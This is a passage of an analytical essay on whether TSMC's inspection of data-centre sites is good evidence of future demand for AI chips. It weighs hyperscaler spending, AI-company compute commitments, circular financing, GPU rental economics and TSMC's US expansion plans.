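Postponement can still hurt a fast-growing supplier. Suppose data centres planned to install 100 units of accelerators in one year and 157 in the next, and 30% of each year's capacity opens a year late. In the second year they would install 70% of 157, plus the 30 left over from the first year:

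0.7 × 157 + 0.3 × 100 ≈ 140

Suppose data centres install 100 units of chips one year and plan to install 157 the next, an increase of 57%. If 30% of sites were a year late, they would install about 140, or 11% less than planned. If every site were a year late, they would install 100, or 36% less. If planned growth were 20% instead of 57%, a one-year delay at 30% of sites would reduce installations by 5%.

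The 30% is illustrative, but Sightline found that 26% of announced capacity was late in 2025 and another 10% had its commercial opening pushed back. The share of late capacity should be lower among projects advanced enough to have ordered chips, so a drop of around a tenth in 2027 is a reasonable guess. Most of it would return in 2028 and 2029.

TSMC could absorb that if its shortage is as large as analysts assumed in July. If demand for N3 and newer processes is 30% to 50% above supply, orders would have to fall by 23% to 33% before any of those machines stood idle. If inflated orders account for part of the gap, TSMC could absorb less.

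A delay at any single site would have little effect on TSMC's revenue. Analysts put accelerators at a mid-teens percentage of that revenue in 2024, or about $13.5 billion. At 57% annual growth, that would reach about $33 billion in 2026. Dividing by the 15 gigawatts calculated above gives very roughly $2 billion of TSMC revenue per gigawatt. A delay to all of Project Lighthouse would postpone less than $3 billion, under 2% of TSMC's expected 2026 revenue.

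Ten such delays in one year would be serious, and 2027 is the worst year for them. TSMC's new N3 fabs in Tainan and Arizona start volume production that year, and chip designers with unused chips could cut their orders just as the extra wafers arrive. Delays that push sites to 2029 would suit TSMC better, because the sites would open when TSMC needs customers for the fabs it is paying for in 2026.

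## Can the buyers pay for the chips, and do they use them?

Besides buildings and power, data centre owners need money to buy chips and enough computing work to use them. A few very rich companies buy most of the world's AI chips. They can pay for what they have ordered for 2026, and probably for 2027. Their orders for 2028 and 2029 depend heavily on a few AI companies that have promised to spend far more than they earn.

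### What the largest buyers spend

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company) spent more than $210 billion on long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). That was 84% more than a year earlier. Most of it went on data centres and the machines in them, though Amazon's total also includes warehouses.

The table compares this spending with the cash each company's business brought in. The cash figures for Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft are estimates based on their free cash flow, which is the cash left after capital spending.

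| | Capital spending, third quarter | Cash from operations, third quarter | Capital spending planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | About $45 billion | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | About $42 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | About $58 billion | About $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | About $33 billion | $135–145 billion |

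Together, the four buyers could pay for about 85% of their spending from the cash they earned that quarter. Microsoft had money to spare, while the other three were short by a combined $45 billion or so and had to use savings or borrow. Amazon accounted for three-quarters of the shortfall. Alphabet's shortfall was partly a one-off, because it paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and built up stocks of the TPU systems it now sells to other companies.

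One quarter of negative cash flow isn't alarming, since a company pays for a server upfront but earns money from it for years. But the group's 12-month free cash flow has fallen from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, and spending is still rising. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a total of $1 trillion that year, about 37% more than in 2026. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai reports an industry forecast of $1.3 trillion.

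Oracle is smaller and has relied more on outside money. At an investor day in October 2026, it said its free cash flow would turn positive in the second half of its 2028 financial year, which ends in May 2028. It promised to raise no more than $20 billion of extra financing before its 2030 financial year, and it expects to cut capital spending in the year from June 2028. Its shares rose more than 13% at one point, Luo Xuelin (罗雪琳, 2026) reported in *Alphabet盘后跌超9% ，三季度营收利润不及预期，云收入同比增长103%*.

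Oracle's cut would come just when TSMC needs customers for the fabs it is building now. The credit rating company S&P expects Oracle, SpaceX and the four companies above to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and to recover only by 2029, according to Yicai. That recovery would be good for TSMC only if it came from growing revenue rather than from buying fewer chips.

### How much do they borrow?

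The largest data centre operators now issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1% in 2024, according to an International Monetary Fund (IMF) report summarised in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026). Investment-grade bonds are those that rating agencies consider fairly safe. The operators' chip purchases now depend partly on what lenders think of AI. Their profits are large enough to support a lot of debt, so the borrowing doesn't mean they are close to running out of money.

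Some of the borrowing doesn't appear in the table. Two Meta data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas should cost $41 billion in total. Meta owns only 20% of them, so other investors have to provide about $33 billion. Meta will pay rent from 2028 at one site and 2029 at the other. Rent is a fixed cost, much like interest on a loan, so Meta has less flexibility than its capital spending figures suggest.

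At the end of September, Alphabet also had $924 billion of purchase commitments for computing equipment, inventory and energy over several years, plus $152 billion of leases that had not started and similar obligations. These commitments are much better evidence of demand than a forecast, because Alphabet would have to pay or renegotiate if it changed its mind. However, they don't show that Alphabet's own customers will need the equipment.

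The IMF is more worried about smaller companies, including "neoclouds" (cloud providers that specialise in renting out AI chips). These companies have more debt and lower profits than Microsoft or Amazon. If lenders lost confidence, they would probably be the first forced to cancel chip orders.

### The AI companies behind the contracts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, is among the largest users of rented computing. It published detailed accounts in November 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, and it had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in other computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses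 $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, after growing 144% in the second. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that the company also went from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million. Those rates imply that revenue growth also slowed in dollars, from about $6.8 billion in the second quarter to about $5.4 billion in the third.

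Anthropic's net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that can convert into shares. The operating loss, only about 3% of revenue, is a better guide to whether Anthropic can pay for computing.

Anthropic mainly blamed the operating loss on expensive short-term computing contracts. A company with spare capacity would have no reason to sign these, so Anthropic probably had more work than its long-term contracts could handle. Some of the slowdown may therefore have come from a shortage of computing rather than customers, though we can't tell from the accounts alone.

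Only $70 billion of the $895 billion is due in the next 12 months. If revenue kept rising by $5.4 billion a quarter, Anthropic would take in about $122 billion over that time, enough to pay the $70 billion and have $52 billion left for everything else. The remaining $825 billion would be harder to pay. Spread evenly over ten years, for example, it would be more than $80 billion a year, and Anthropic's current annual revenue is about $68 billion. Anthropic can pay that only if it keeps growing or investors make up the difference.

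OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has made even larger commitments. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in November 2025 that it expected to end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion and had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That was roughly 70 times its annual revenue, compared with about 13 times for Anthropic's stated commitments a year later. The comparison is unfair to OpenAI because its revenue has had a year to grow, and some of the commitments in Altman's total may not have been binding.

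Microsoft's accounts give a rough idea of OpenAI's losses, because Microsoft owns part of the company. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results show that its investment in OpenAI reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Microsoft's stake was around 30%, which implies that OpenAI lost about $10 billion that quarter. A year later the investment added $0.2 billion to Microsoft's income. This doesn't prove that OpenAI had become profitable, since a gain in the value of the stake could have outweighed Microsoft's share of any losses.

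Adding these commitments to the cloud providers' own could count some equipment twice. Anthropic rents Google's chips, for instance, so Anthropic's $895 billion and Alphabet's $924 billion may partly cover the same equipment.

### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier gives money to a customer, which uses it to buy the supplier's products. Suppose a chip designer invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the designer's chips, and the chips cost $3 billion to make. The designer has in effect exchanged those chips for shares in the AI company, but it reports $10 billion of revenue.

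TSMC would be paid for making those chips, and someone may well use them. But the order shows only that the designer believes in the AI company, which is much weaker evidence than an order from a company paying with revenue from its users. Cisco also lent money to its customers before its sales collapsed in 2001.

Microsoft, for example, began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and eventually committed about $13 billion. OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025 left Microsoft with about 27% of the company. Microsoft (2025) told analysts that month that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

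Microsoft has to buy more accelerators to supply that computing. OpenAI pays Microsoft for the computing as it uses it, and Microsoft can report those payments as Azure revenue. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI also gains value if OpenAI's value rises.

But Microsoft's money can pay for only a small part of its sales to OpenAI. Its $13 billion is about 5% of what OpenAI promised to spend, and the other 95% has to come from OpenAI's users, lenders or other investors. The larger danger is that if OpenAI failed, Microsoft's stake would lose value at the same time as it lost a huge customer and had data centres to fill.

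The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk", and found it in many other deals. Vamvakidis and Wu write in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (2026) that the IMF reviewed 14 such deals made since 2023. AI companies received about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, and promised $1.4 trillion of future revenue in return. Even if they spent all the financing on those promises, they would still have to find $450 billion elsewhere. According to Stan, a handful of companies account for most of the financing and the promises, so the risks of the 14 deals are not independent.

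Outsiders may not know about every link. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, warned in June that companies often disclose the terms of these deals poorly. The BIS also saw a risk that borrowers would pledge the same asset to more than one lender, according to Quartz (2026).

### How busy are the chips?

Computing utilisation is the share of installed AI computing that is doing useful work. It would be the best evidence on whether data centres need more chips, but cloud providers rarely publish it, and its definition varies. A cloud provider may count a chip as used when a customer has rented it, even if it is idle, while an engineer may count only the hours when the chip is running a program.

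Researchers often use a stricter measure, which compares the calculations a chip completes for the AI model with its theoretical maximum. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 Nvidia GPUs, which achieved 38% to 43% of that maximum, according to its paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The GPUs were in use almost all the time, but they spent much of that time moving data or waiting for each other. So a data centre with 40% utilisation by this measure could have no room for another customer.

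Rental prices are easier to observe. They usually fall as a chip gets older, because newer ones do the same work for less. In June 2025 Amazon cut the price of some Nvidia GPUs by up to 45%. In January 2026 it raised the price of reserving a machine with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs by about 15%, to $39.80 an hour in most places, or roughly $5 per GPU. A rise in the price of an ageing chip is strong evidence that customers were competing for it in January, but weaker evidence about October.

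Whether a rental price is high enough depends on how long the chip lasts and how much of the time someone rents it. At the $50 billion per gigawatt that Wei quoted, each GPU accounts for about $140,000 of investment. Alphabet spends roughly 65% of its data centre budget on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and the rest on buildings and other long-lived items. The table shows the hourly rent that would cover the investment and the electricity, based on the same split, a 20-year life for buildings and an electricity price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

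| Share of hours rented | Rent needed if servers last six years | Rent needed if servers last four years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $2.45 | $3.41 |
| 70% | $3.15 | $4.39 |
| 50% | $4.41 | $6.15 |

At $5 an hour, a cloud provider could cover these costs by renting out its GPUs less than half the time, if the servers lasted six years. But large customers pay much less than the public price, and the table leaves out staff, interest and profit. The newest GPUs should rent for more than an H200, though. Most importantly, shortening a server's life from six years to four raises the break-even rent by about 40%, so a busy data centre can still lose money if new chips make old ones obsolete faster than its owner expects.

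### Shortages and backlogs

Cloud providers say they could sell more computing if they had it. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft also charged more for the use of high-quality AI models than it had expected, according to Gelonghui's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026).

A shortage was also part of the reason Microsoft spent less than planned. It spent $45.2 billion, after forecasting more than $50 billion, as Bishop (2026) noted in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*. Hood explained that some computing capacity from outside suppliers would arrive late, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that Microsoft was losing interest in AI.

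Microsoft has a reason to emphasise shortages, because they make slow growth look like a supply problem and justify more spending. The rise in Azure's revenue growth from 43% to 48% in a quarter is more convincing, because customers were paying for the extra capacity as Microsoft added it. But a shortage shows only that buyers want more at today's prices. AI companies that lose money can buy more computing than their users pay for, as long as investors cover the difference.

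In October 2025 Hood said that Microsoft bought GPUs and other short-lived equipment to match the length of customers' contracts, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. Most chips Microsoft orders should therefore already have a paying customer. The risk for TSMC is that Microsoft could reduce its chip orders quickly if customers stopped signing contracts, even while it was still paying rent on its buildings, where leases can last up to 20 years.

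Microsoft had a contract backlog of $677 billion at the end of September 2026, 73% more than a year earlier. The backlog is the value of everything business customers have agreed to buy but not yet received, including office software. OpenAI signed a $250 billion agreement during that year. Without it, the backlog would have grown by about 9%, ignoring the part OpenAI has already used.

Microsoft (2026) told analysts in January that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the backlog, which was then $625 billion. If an AI company ran out of money, a cloud provider such as Microsoft might have to accept less than it was owed under a signed contract, as Cisco's suppliers did in 2001.

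The backlog was also about the same as in the previous quarter, and below the $706 billion analysts had expected. New business bookings fell 12% from a year earlier, which Gelonghui attributed to an unusually large Azure order in the earlier period. One quarter distorted by a single order is weak evidence of a trend, but it shows how few customers the growth depends on.

### Growth in use

AI use is growing much faster than the supply of chips. Customers of Amazon's Bedrock service, which lets companies run various AI models, used nearly 17 times as many tokens as a year earlier. Spending by Fortune 500 customers rose nearly sevenfold, according to Yicai. If all Bedrock customers had raised their spending at the same rate, the average price of a token would have fallen by about 60%.

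Spending is a more useful figure than token counts. An AI agent can use thousands of tokens to check its own work, so token counts can rise without users getting much more value. A business that pays seven times as much has presumably decided that the results are worth something, but some of the money comes from trial projects that the business may not continue.

Paid use of Microsoft's AI tools is growing quickly too. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that the number of Copilot customers who pay by use grew more than 75% in a quarter. Customers of GitHub, Microsoft's programming site, more than doubled the credits they spent on AI agents. Microsoft did not give the underlying amounts, so these could be large increases from a small base. GitHub had also recently switched to charging by use, which could exaggerate the growth in credits.

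### Is it a bubble?

AI spending is a bubble if companies are buying far more computing than users will ever pay for at a profitable price. Growth in cloud revenue suggests that this had not happened by late 2026. Third-quarter revenue was $46.0 billion at Amazon's cloud business AWS, $33.2 billion at Azure and $30.7 billion at Google Cloud. Their combined revenue was about $39 billion higher than in the same quarter of 2025, an increase of $157 billion at an annual rate.

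Their owners plan to spend about $590 billion on long-lived assets in 2026. That adds about $74 billion a year to their costs if equipment and buildings last as long as in the rental table, or about $106 billion if servers last four years. The extra revenue covers either amount, though it also has to pay for electricity, staff and interest. AWS and Google Cloud already make operating profits of 39% and 36% of revenue.

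The result depends on growth continuing. If the three companies spent $800 billion in 2027, their costs would rise by about another $100 billion a year, assuming servers last six years. Their cloud businesses now bring in about $440 billion a year in total. If growth slowed from 56% to 20%, those businesses would add only $88 billion of revenue in a year, which would not cover the cost of the new equipment.

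Some of the revenue is also less secure than it looks. Anthropic has to pay $70 billion over the next year, an amount equal to about a sixth of the three businesses' annual revenue, although some of it will go to other suppliers. OpenAI's payments are additional. Part of Google Cloud's growth came from selling TPU systems, which is evidence that customers want the machines but not yet that they are using them.

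In October 2026, the IMF warned about what would happen if AI investment and profits disappointed. It named a fall in AI-related shares and debt as one of three main threats to financial markets. In April, it had said that the effect of circular financing on financial stability "appears modest currently". The October warning is more serious, but the IMF was describing how a downturn could spread, not predicting one.

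Higher interest rates could cause trouble even if people keep using AI. Vamvakidis and Wu say that rising bond yields could reduce the value of AI companies. Inflation makes higher yields more likely, and global inflation rose by half a percentage point after the Iran conflict closed the Strait of Hormuz in early 2026, according to Fortune (2026). An extra percentage point of interest on the $650 billion of debt in the IMF's 14 deals would eventually cost $6.5 billion a year. Anthropic or OpenAI could probably pay its share, but either company would suffer much more if investors refused to provide new money.

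Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that AWS could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and that Amazon could pay for the expansion. If AWS grows that fast, it alone would add enough revenue to justify much of Amazon's spending. Investors were less sure, and Amazon's shares fell by almost 7% at one point after its results. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% in a day, the largest daily fall since the company went public, although Google Cloud had doubled its revenue.

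Prices, paid use and revenue all support Jassy's view of current demand, but the IMF has the better case on how fragile the financing is. Both affect TSMC, because a cloud provider whose chips are fully rented may still have to delay its next order if its largest customer can't raise money.

### Would more efficient models need fewer chips?

If a better model or program does the same work with a tenth of the computing, a data centre needs a tenth of the chips for that work. But the work becomes cheaper, so people want more of it. The extra use can outweigh the saving, which economists call the Jevons paradox. It is named after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

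The outcome depends on how strongly use responds to price. If efficiency improves by a factor of k and the price falls to match, the number of chips needed changes by this factor:

k^(e − 1)

Here e is the price elasticity of demand. An elasticity of 1 means use rises just enough to cancel the saving. The table shows the effect of a tenfold improvement.

| Elasticity | Change in use | Change in chips needed |
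|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | Falls by 68% |
| 1 | 10 times | None |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times |

Nobody knows the elasticity for AI. Use of Bedrock grew enormously while the price of a token apparently fell by 60%, but this is weak evidence that the elasticity is very high. The models also became much more capable that year, so customers would have used them more even at the old price.

Investors have underestimated demand for AI chips before. In January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta still plan to spend nearly three times as much in 2026 as they did in 2024. They kept buying chips as models got cheaper, though they might have bought even more otherwise.

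During a shortage, efficiency has little effect on chip orders. In the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft's engineers got more work out of its GPUs and other hardware. The company used the freed capacity to serve more customers on Foundry, its service for building AI applications, because customers were already waiting. Without that backlog, the improvement would have let Microsoft put off buying more chips.

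Meta expects to make its AI system Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If all AI work improved that much and the number of chips grew by 57%, in line with TSMC's January forecast, AI use would have to grow almost sixteenfold to keep all the chips in use. Bedrock's token count grew slightly more than that in the past year, but it would have to grow that much again from a much higher starting point.

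## How much does TSMC's check prove?

TSMC's check is modest evidence that the data centres due in 2027 will be ready for their chips. It is very weak evidence about 2028 and 2029, when most of the fabs TSMC is now paying for will need customers. The check is also much more informative to TSMC, which knows what its team found, than to anyone else. TSMC's building decisions are better evidence of what it expects, but some of its American projects have other explanations.

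### What can a visitor see?

A visitor to a data centre site can see foundations, steel, cooling units, transformers and the substation. The electrical equipment matters most, because it can take longer to arrive than the building's shell takes to build. A finished shell with no transformers beside it is probably a long way from opening. A live substation is even better evidence, because it shows how much power the site can draw now. If the owner is willing, a visitor can also read the owner's agreement with the utility.

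Visiting a site can't show whether it will get the approvals it still needs. Someone who toured Oracle's campus in Wisconsin in October 2026 would have seen half-finished buildings and plenty of activity, but the campus still lacked permission for its power lines, and the state may not rule on them until October 2027.

A site also looks the same whether its owner is paying from profits or from a loan that it may be unable to renew. A tour would not reveal paying users either, though the owner could show the visitor contracts for the first few years.

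The larger problem is that construction of some of the data centres may not have started when TSMC did its check. TSMC's extra Tainan fab, for example, is due to start volume production in the first half of 2028. Because the chips take time to make and package, its first accelerators would reach data centres in the second half of that year. A data centre takes 12 to 18 months to build, so the sites for those chips may not break ground until 2027. At sites where construction hadn't started, the team could have checked land, permits and the queue for grid connections, but not building progress.

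### Can we trust TSMC's account?

TSMC has a strong reason to find out the truth, because it pays for any fab that stands idle. Checking is also very cheap compared with its capital spending, which was $13.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $150 million a day, according to Zhang Yaqi's translation of the October call. If the team cost a few million dollars, TSMC would recover the money by avoiding an hour or two of wasted spending. The trip therefore doesn't imply that TSMC had serious doubts, because a company spending this much should check even if it is fairly confident.

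TSMC could also survive overbuilding, though its profits would suffer badly. It had about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, and its operations that quarter brought in about twice what it spent on fabs and machines.

TSMC's public statements should be treated with more caution, because the company gains from reassuring investors. *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push* (Monica Chen, 2026) reports that investors worried in July that building abroad would squeeze TSMC's profits. Good news from data centres helps to justify the expense. The sell-off on the day of the call did not prompt the check, since the team had already reported back by then, but investors had been nervous about AI spending for much longer.

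TSMC's shares also trade in New York, so Wei would have run a legal risk if he had invented the team or its findings. The usual warning at the start of the call, that forward-looking statements may turn out wrong, protects forecasts but gives much less protection to false statements about past events. But "good" is so vague that almost no finding could prove it false. It is reasonable to believe that the team exists and had found nothing alarming, but not to assume that the sites are on schedule.

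Knowing which buildings are ready may also have helped TSMC send scarce chips to the customers able to use them soonest, as it tried to do in 2021, though Wei didn't mention this use of the check. And a cloud provider that expects a visit has less reason to exaggerate its progress.

### How far should good feedback move us?

Bayes' rule gives a way to work this out. Good feedback is useful only if it is more likely when the sites are ready than when they are late. Suppose we start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the sites will be ready on time. Suppose also that the team would bring back good feedback 90% of the time if they will be ready, and 60% of the time if they will be late. All of these numbers are illustrative. Then:

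P(ready | good) = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

The chance rises only from 50% to 60%. The 60% figure for late sites is plausible because a project can appear to be on schedule a year before it misses its date. Many delays come near the end of a project, when equipment is installed and tested, and others come from a grid approval that has nothing to do with the site.

Bad feedback would have been much more informative. On the same assumptions, TSMC would get bad feedback 10% of the time if the sites were going to be ready and 40% of the time if they weren't, so getting it would cut the chance that they'd be ready from 50% to 20%. The trip was therefore worth making, even though the good feedback changes that chance only a little.

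The check should change outsiders' views less than TSMC's, because outsiders have only Wei's summary. If Wei called half of all disappointing reports "good", the public would hear "good" 95% of the time if the sites were going to be ready and 80% if they were going to be late.

| Evidence | How likely if sites will be ready | How likely if sites will be late | Chance of readiness, starting from 50% |
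|---|---|---|---|
| Good feedback, as TSMC heard it | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| "Good", as the public heard it | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Bad feedback, as TSMC heard it | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| A stricter test, such as power already connected | 90% | 10% | 90% |

The starting point matters too. Someone who already put the chance at 80% would go to 86% on TSMC's evidence.

A large random sample would be far more convincing. If 30% of all sites were running late, the chance that ten sites picked at random would all be on time is about 3% (0.7¹⁰), so ten good reports would be strong evidence that fewer than 30% were late. But if the cloud providers chose the ten, they could easily find ten that were on time even if half of their projects were late.

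TSMC's check provides little evidence about whether anyone needs the chips, because a cloud provider that has overestimated demand will build its substation just as carefully as one that hasn't.

### Would another method work better?

Satellite images cover every large site, and owners can't choose which sites analysts see. Analysts can also buy new images every few weeks to measure progress. The images work well for anything outdoors, such as the cooling units missing from several buildings in Denton, Texas, in October 2025. They are poor at showing what is happening inside, and would have missed the late electrical work at DataOne's site in New Jersey.

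Utility and regulatory filings cover plans further into the future. For Oracle's Wisconsin campus, they were more useful than a visit because they showed that the power line had not been approved and gave enough dates to estimate when it might be. But disclosure rules differ between states, and many contracts are confidential. Requests for power are also easy to inflate, as the 410 gigawatts of applications in Texas showed.

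Analysts also ask suppliers of transformers, servers or chip packaging how much they have sold and when they will deliver it. These surveys cover the whole industry at once and can reveal a shortage early. But they can double-count demand, because several suppliers bidding for the same project may each report it.

A supplier can also require buyers to commit money based on their forecasts. During the current memory shortage, memory makers have sought long-term contracts and advance payment. Paying early shows that a buyer believes its own forecast, which an inspection can't show. But the buyer may still be wrong or run out of money, and a binding contract doesn't get a power line built any sooner.

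| Method | What it shows best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Site visit | Equipment and work inside the building | The host may choose the site |
| Satellite images | Outdoor progress at many sites | Can't show indoor work or contracts |
| Utility filings | Power supply years ahead | Patchy disclosure and speculative requests |
| Supplier surveys | Shortages and orders across the industry | Several suppliers may count one project |
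| Prepaid or long-term contracts | Whether the buyer believes its forecast | The buyer may be wrong or unable to pay |

TSMC may be moving towards stricter contracts. AiSeek's *TSMC adds $100 billion to Arizona plans* (2026), an automated news summary, mentions a report that TSMC will raise prices by up to 10% from 2027 and add a surcharge on orders above what a customer has committed to buy. TSMC did not confirm the figures when an analyst asked, and Wei said only that its pricing was "very strategic".

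If the report is right, the surcharge's effect depends on whether the commitments are binding. Binding commitments would discourage exaggeration. But if customers could drop their commitments for free, the surcharge would encourage them to overcommit, making order inflation worse.

The methods work best together. TSMC could use satellite images to find the sites that look late, read the utility filings for those sites, and then visit them. Unlike outside analysts, TSMC can also ask chip designers which customers their chips are for. An analyst may discover that a building is six months behind, but usually won't know how many accelerators are due there.

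### Is TSMC spending as if it believes the result?

TSMC would have little reason to keep expanding if its team had found a serious problem, so its decisions since October are useful evidence of what the team found. TSMC has committed much more money in some of those decisions than in others.

| Project | Position in early December 2026 | How firmly TSMC is committed |
|---|---|---|
| Second Arizona fab (N3) | Building finished; TSMC was installing machines in October; production due in the third quarter of 2027 | Very firmly |
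| Extra Tainan fab (N3) | Production planned for the first half of 2028 | Firmly, with a date |
| Fifth Arizona fab | Ground broken on 4 December | Partly, as most of the cost comes later |
| Texas fabs | Under evaluation in October | Not committed |
| Using part of Terafab | Talks in October, no deal | Not committed |

The extra Tainan fab is the most convincing of these. TSMC gave it a date, and because it is in Taiwan, American politics can't explain the decision to build it. Wei told analysts that demand was "still far above our capability today to supply", ABC News reported, and one would expect someone who believed that to build more fabs.

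The Tainan fab does not confirm the team's findings, though. Fabs usually take two or three years to build, but TSMC expects this one to be in production within about 20 months, so it had probably begun preparing before the team reported. TSMC may have planned both the fab and the trip because of what it already believed about demand.

TSMC left its 2026 capital spending forecast unchanged in October, so the good feedback did not lead it to spend more that year. This means little, because machines were scarce and only eleven weeks of the year remained. The 2027 budget will be a better test, but it will also reflect many other things, including the price of machines.

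TSMC's statements about its expansion also need some care, because Zhang's summary of the call gives nearly 25 projects under construction worldwide, while the transcript below it gives nearly 20 factories. The lower figure fits Wei's breakdown by region, so it is probably the better count of factories.

### Texas, Sherman and Terafab

Arthur Zhang (2026) noted in *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk's Terafab* that, by the October call, TSMC had not announced an amount, a site or a timetable for building in Texas. The figures in circulation come from press reports. Stan (2026), in *TSMC eyes a multibillion-dollar Texas campus for more AI chips*, put the cost at at least $20 billion per fab. Taiwan's Liberty Times, in *台積電德州新廠傳砸3.8兆？* (2026), cited American reports of up to six fabs near Dallas. Six fabs at that price would cost at least $120 billion.

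A smaller project then appeared in Sherman, a city north of Dallas. *TSMC's next US chip plant could land in Sherman* (Sherri Wang, 2026) reports that Texas development documents describe two semiconductor fabs costing $45 billion in total but don't identify the manufacturer. At $22.5 billion each, the fabs would fit the reported price of TSMC's Texas plans, but other companies could be planning fabs at that price too. The Sherman project should not count as a TSMC investment until someone names the manufacturer.

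The Terafab talks concern a fab complex that SpaceX plans to build in Grimes County, northwest of Houston. Its first phase should cost more than $16.8 billion, less than the reported price of one TSMC fab in Texas. Texas has offered a $30 million grant. SpaceX and Tesla have agreed on a general framework but still have to negotiate specific projects, dates and spending.

Wei and Elon Musk disagree about who would run Terafab. Musk wrote on 7 October that his companies would build and run it and that TSMC might sublease part of it. Eight days later Wei said TSMC was open to various arrangements, but "the fab has to be run by TSMC". They may simply have been bargaining in public.

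A deal would be evidence of strong demand, mostly on Musk's side, because a customer willing to build its own fab evidently doubts it can buy enough chips elsewhere. The deal would be weaker evidence of TSMC's confidence, since a company leasing part of someone else's fab loses less if demand falls than one paying for the whole building.

### Did TSMC add another $100 billion in December?

TSMC announced no new American investment on 4 December 2026, despite headlines saying it had. At the ground-breaking for its fifth Arizona fab, Wei announced an additional $100 billion, with President Donald Trump present. Deutscher reported that this was on top of the $265 billion TSMC had already promised. Trump put the new total at $365 billion.

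TSMC corrected this within hours. A spokesperson said Wei had meant the $100 billion he announced in July, and the company wrote that its "official investment in Arizona remains US$265 billion", according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). The White House still stood by $365 billion.

The US government's own records support TSMC's figure of $265 billion. The U.S. Department of Commerce gave that total in July, with the new money included, in *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). Huang Junkai's (黃俊凱, 2026) *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the same figure twice at the ceremony before Trump corrected him to $365 billion. The department later posted the higher figure as well.

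In 2020, TSMC promised $12 billion for its first Arizona fab, and by early 2025 it had raised its commitment to $65 billion. It added $100 billion in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026. The plan now covers 12 fabs and packaging plants, plus a research centre.

AiSeek reports that TSMC has set no timetable for the full $265 billion. In July, the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN reported in *台積法說／加碼千億後美國總共幾座廠？* (2026) that the pace of building would depend on the market and on costs. This makes the total hard to interpret. Spread evenly over ten years, it would be $26.5 billion a year, or about 43% of TSMC's 2026 capital spending, and over 20 years it would be half that.

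Trump also said the fifth fab would make the world's first 1.4-nanometre chips, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng's *特朗普称美国将产出全球首批1.4纳米芯片，台积电魏哲家抛出两个玩笑* (2026). This is very unlikely. TSMC plans to start volume production with that process, which it calls A14, in 2028, but a fab that broke ground in December 2026 would normally not be finished until 2029, or the very end of 2028 at best.

### Why else would TSMC build in America?

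TSMC decides how much to build mainly from the demand it expects, but other things also affect where it builds. American fabs are expensive, and TSMC expects its overseas fabs to take nearly 2 percentage points off its gross margin in 2026, rising to 3 or 4 points over the next few years. On 2026 revenue of about $176 billion, 4 points would be $7 billion a year. If TSMC cared only about meeting demand cheaply, it would build as much as it could in Taiwan.

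Politics explains part of the difference. The Commerce Department presented the July investment as a result of a US-Taiwan trade deal announced in January. Trump credits his tariffs, which companies don't pay on goods they make in the United States. In July, TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, instead tied the Arizona expansion to years of strong AI demand (Yang, 2026, *TSMC sees structural AI growth, expands Arizona capex*).

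Both explanations are probably true. TSMC would not build fabs on this scale if it expected them to stand empty, but it had a good reason to announce a large round number before it knew when it would spend the money. Wei had made the March 2025 promise at the White House, and he joked at the ceremony that every meeting with the president cost him another $100 billion, as Taiwan's I-Media reported in *魏哲家笑稱每次見川普都要增加1千億美元投資* (2026).

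Subsidies matter less. TSMC can receive up to $6.6 billion, about 2.5% of $265 billion, under the CHIPS Act, an American law that supports domestic chipmaking.

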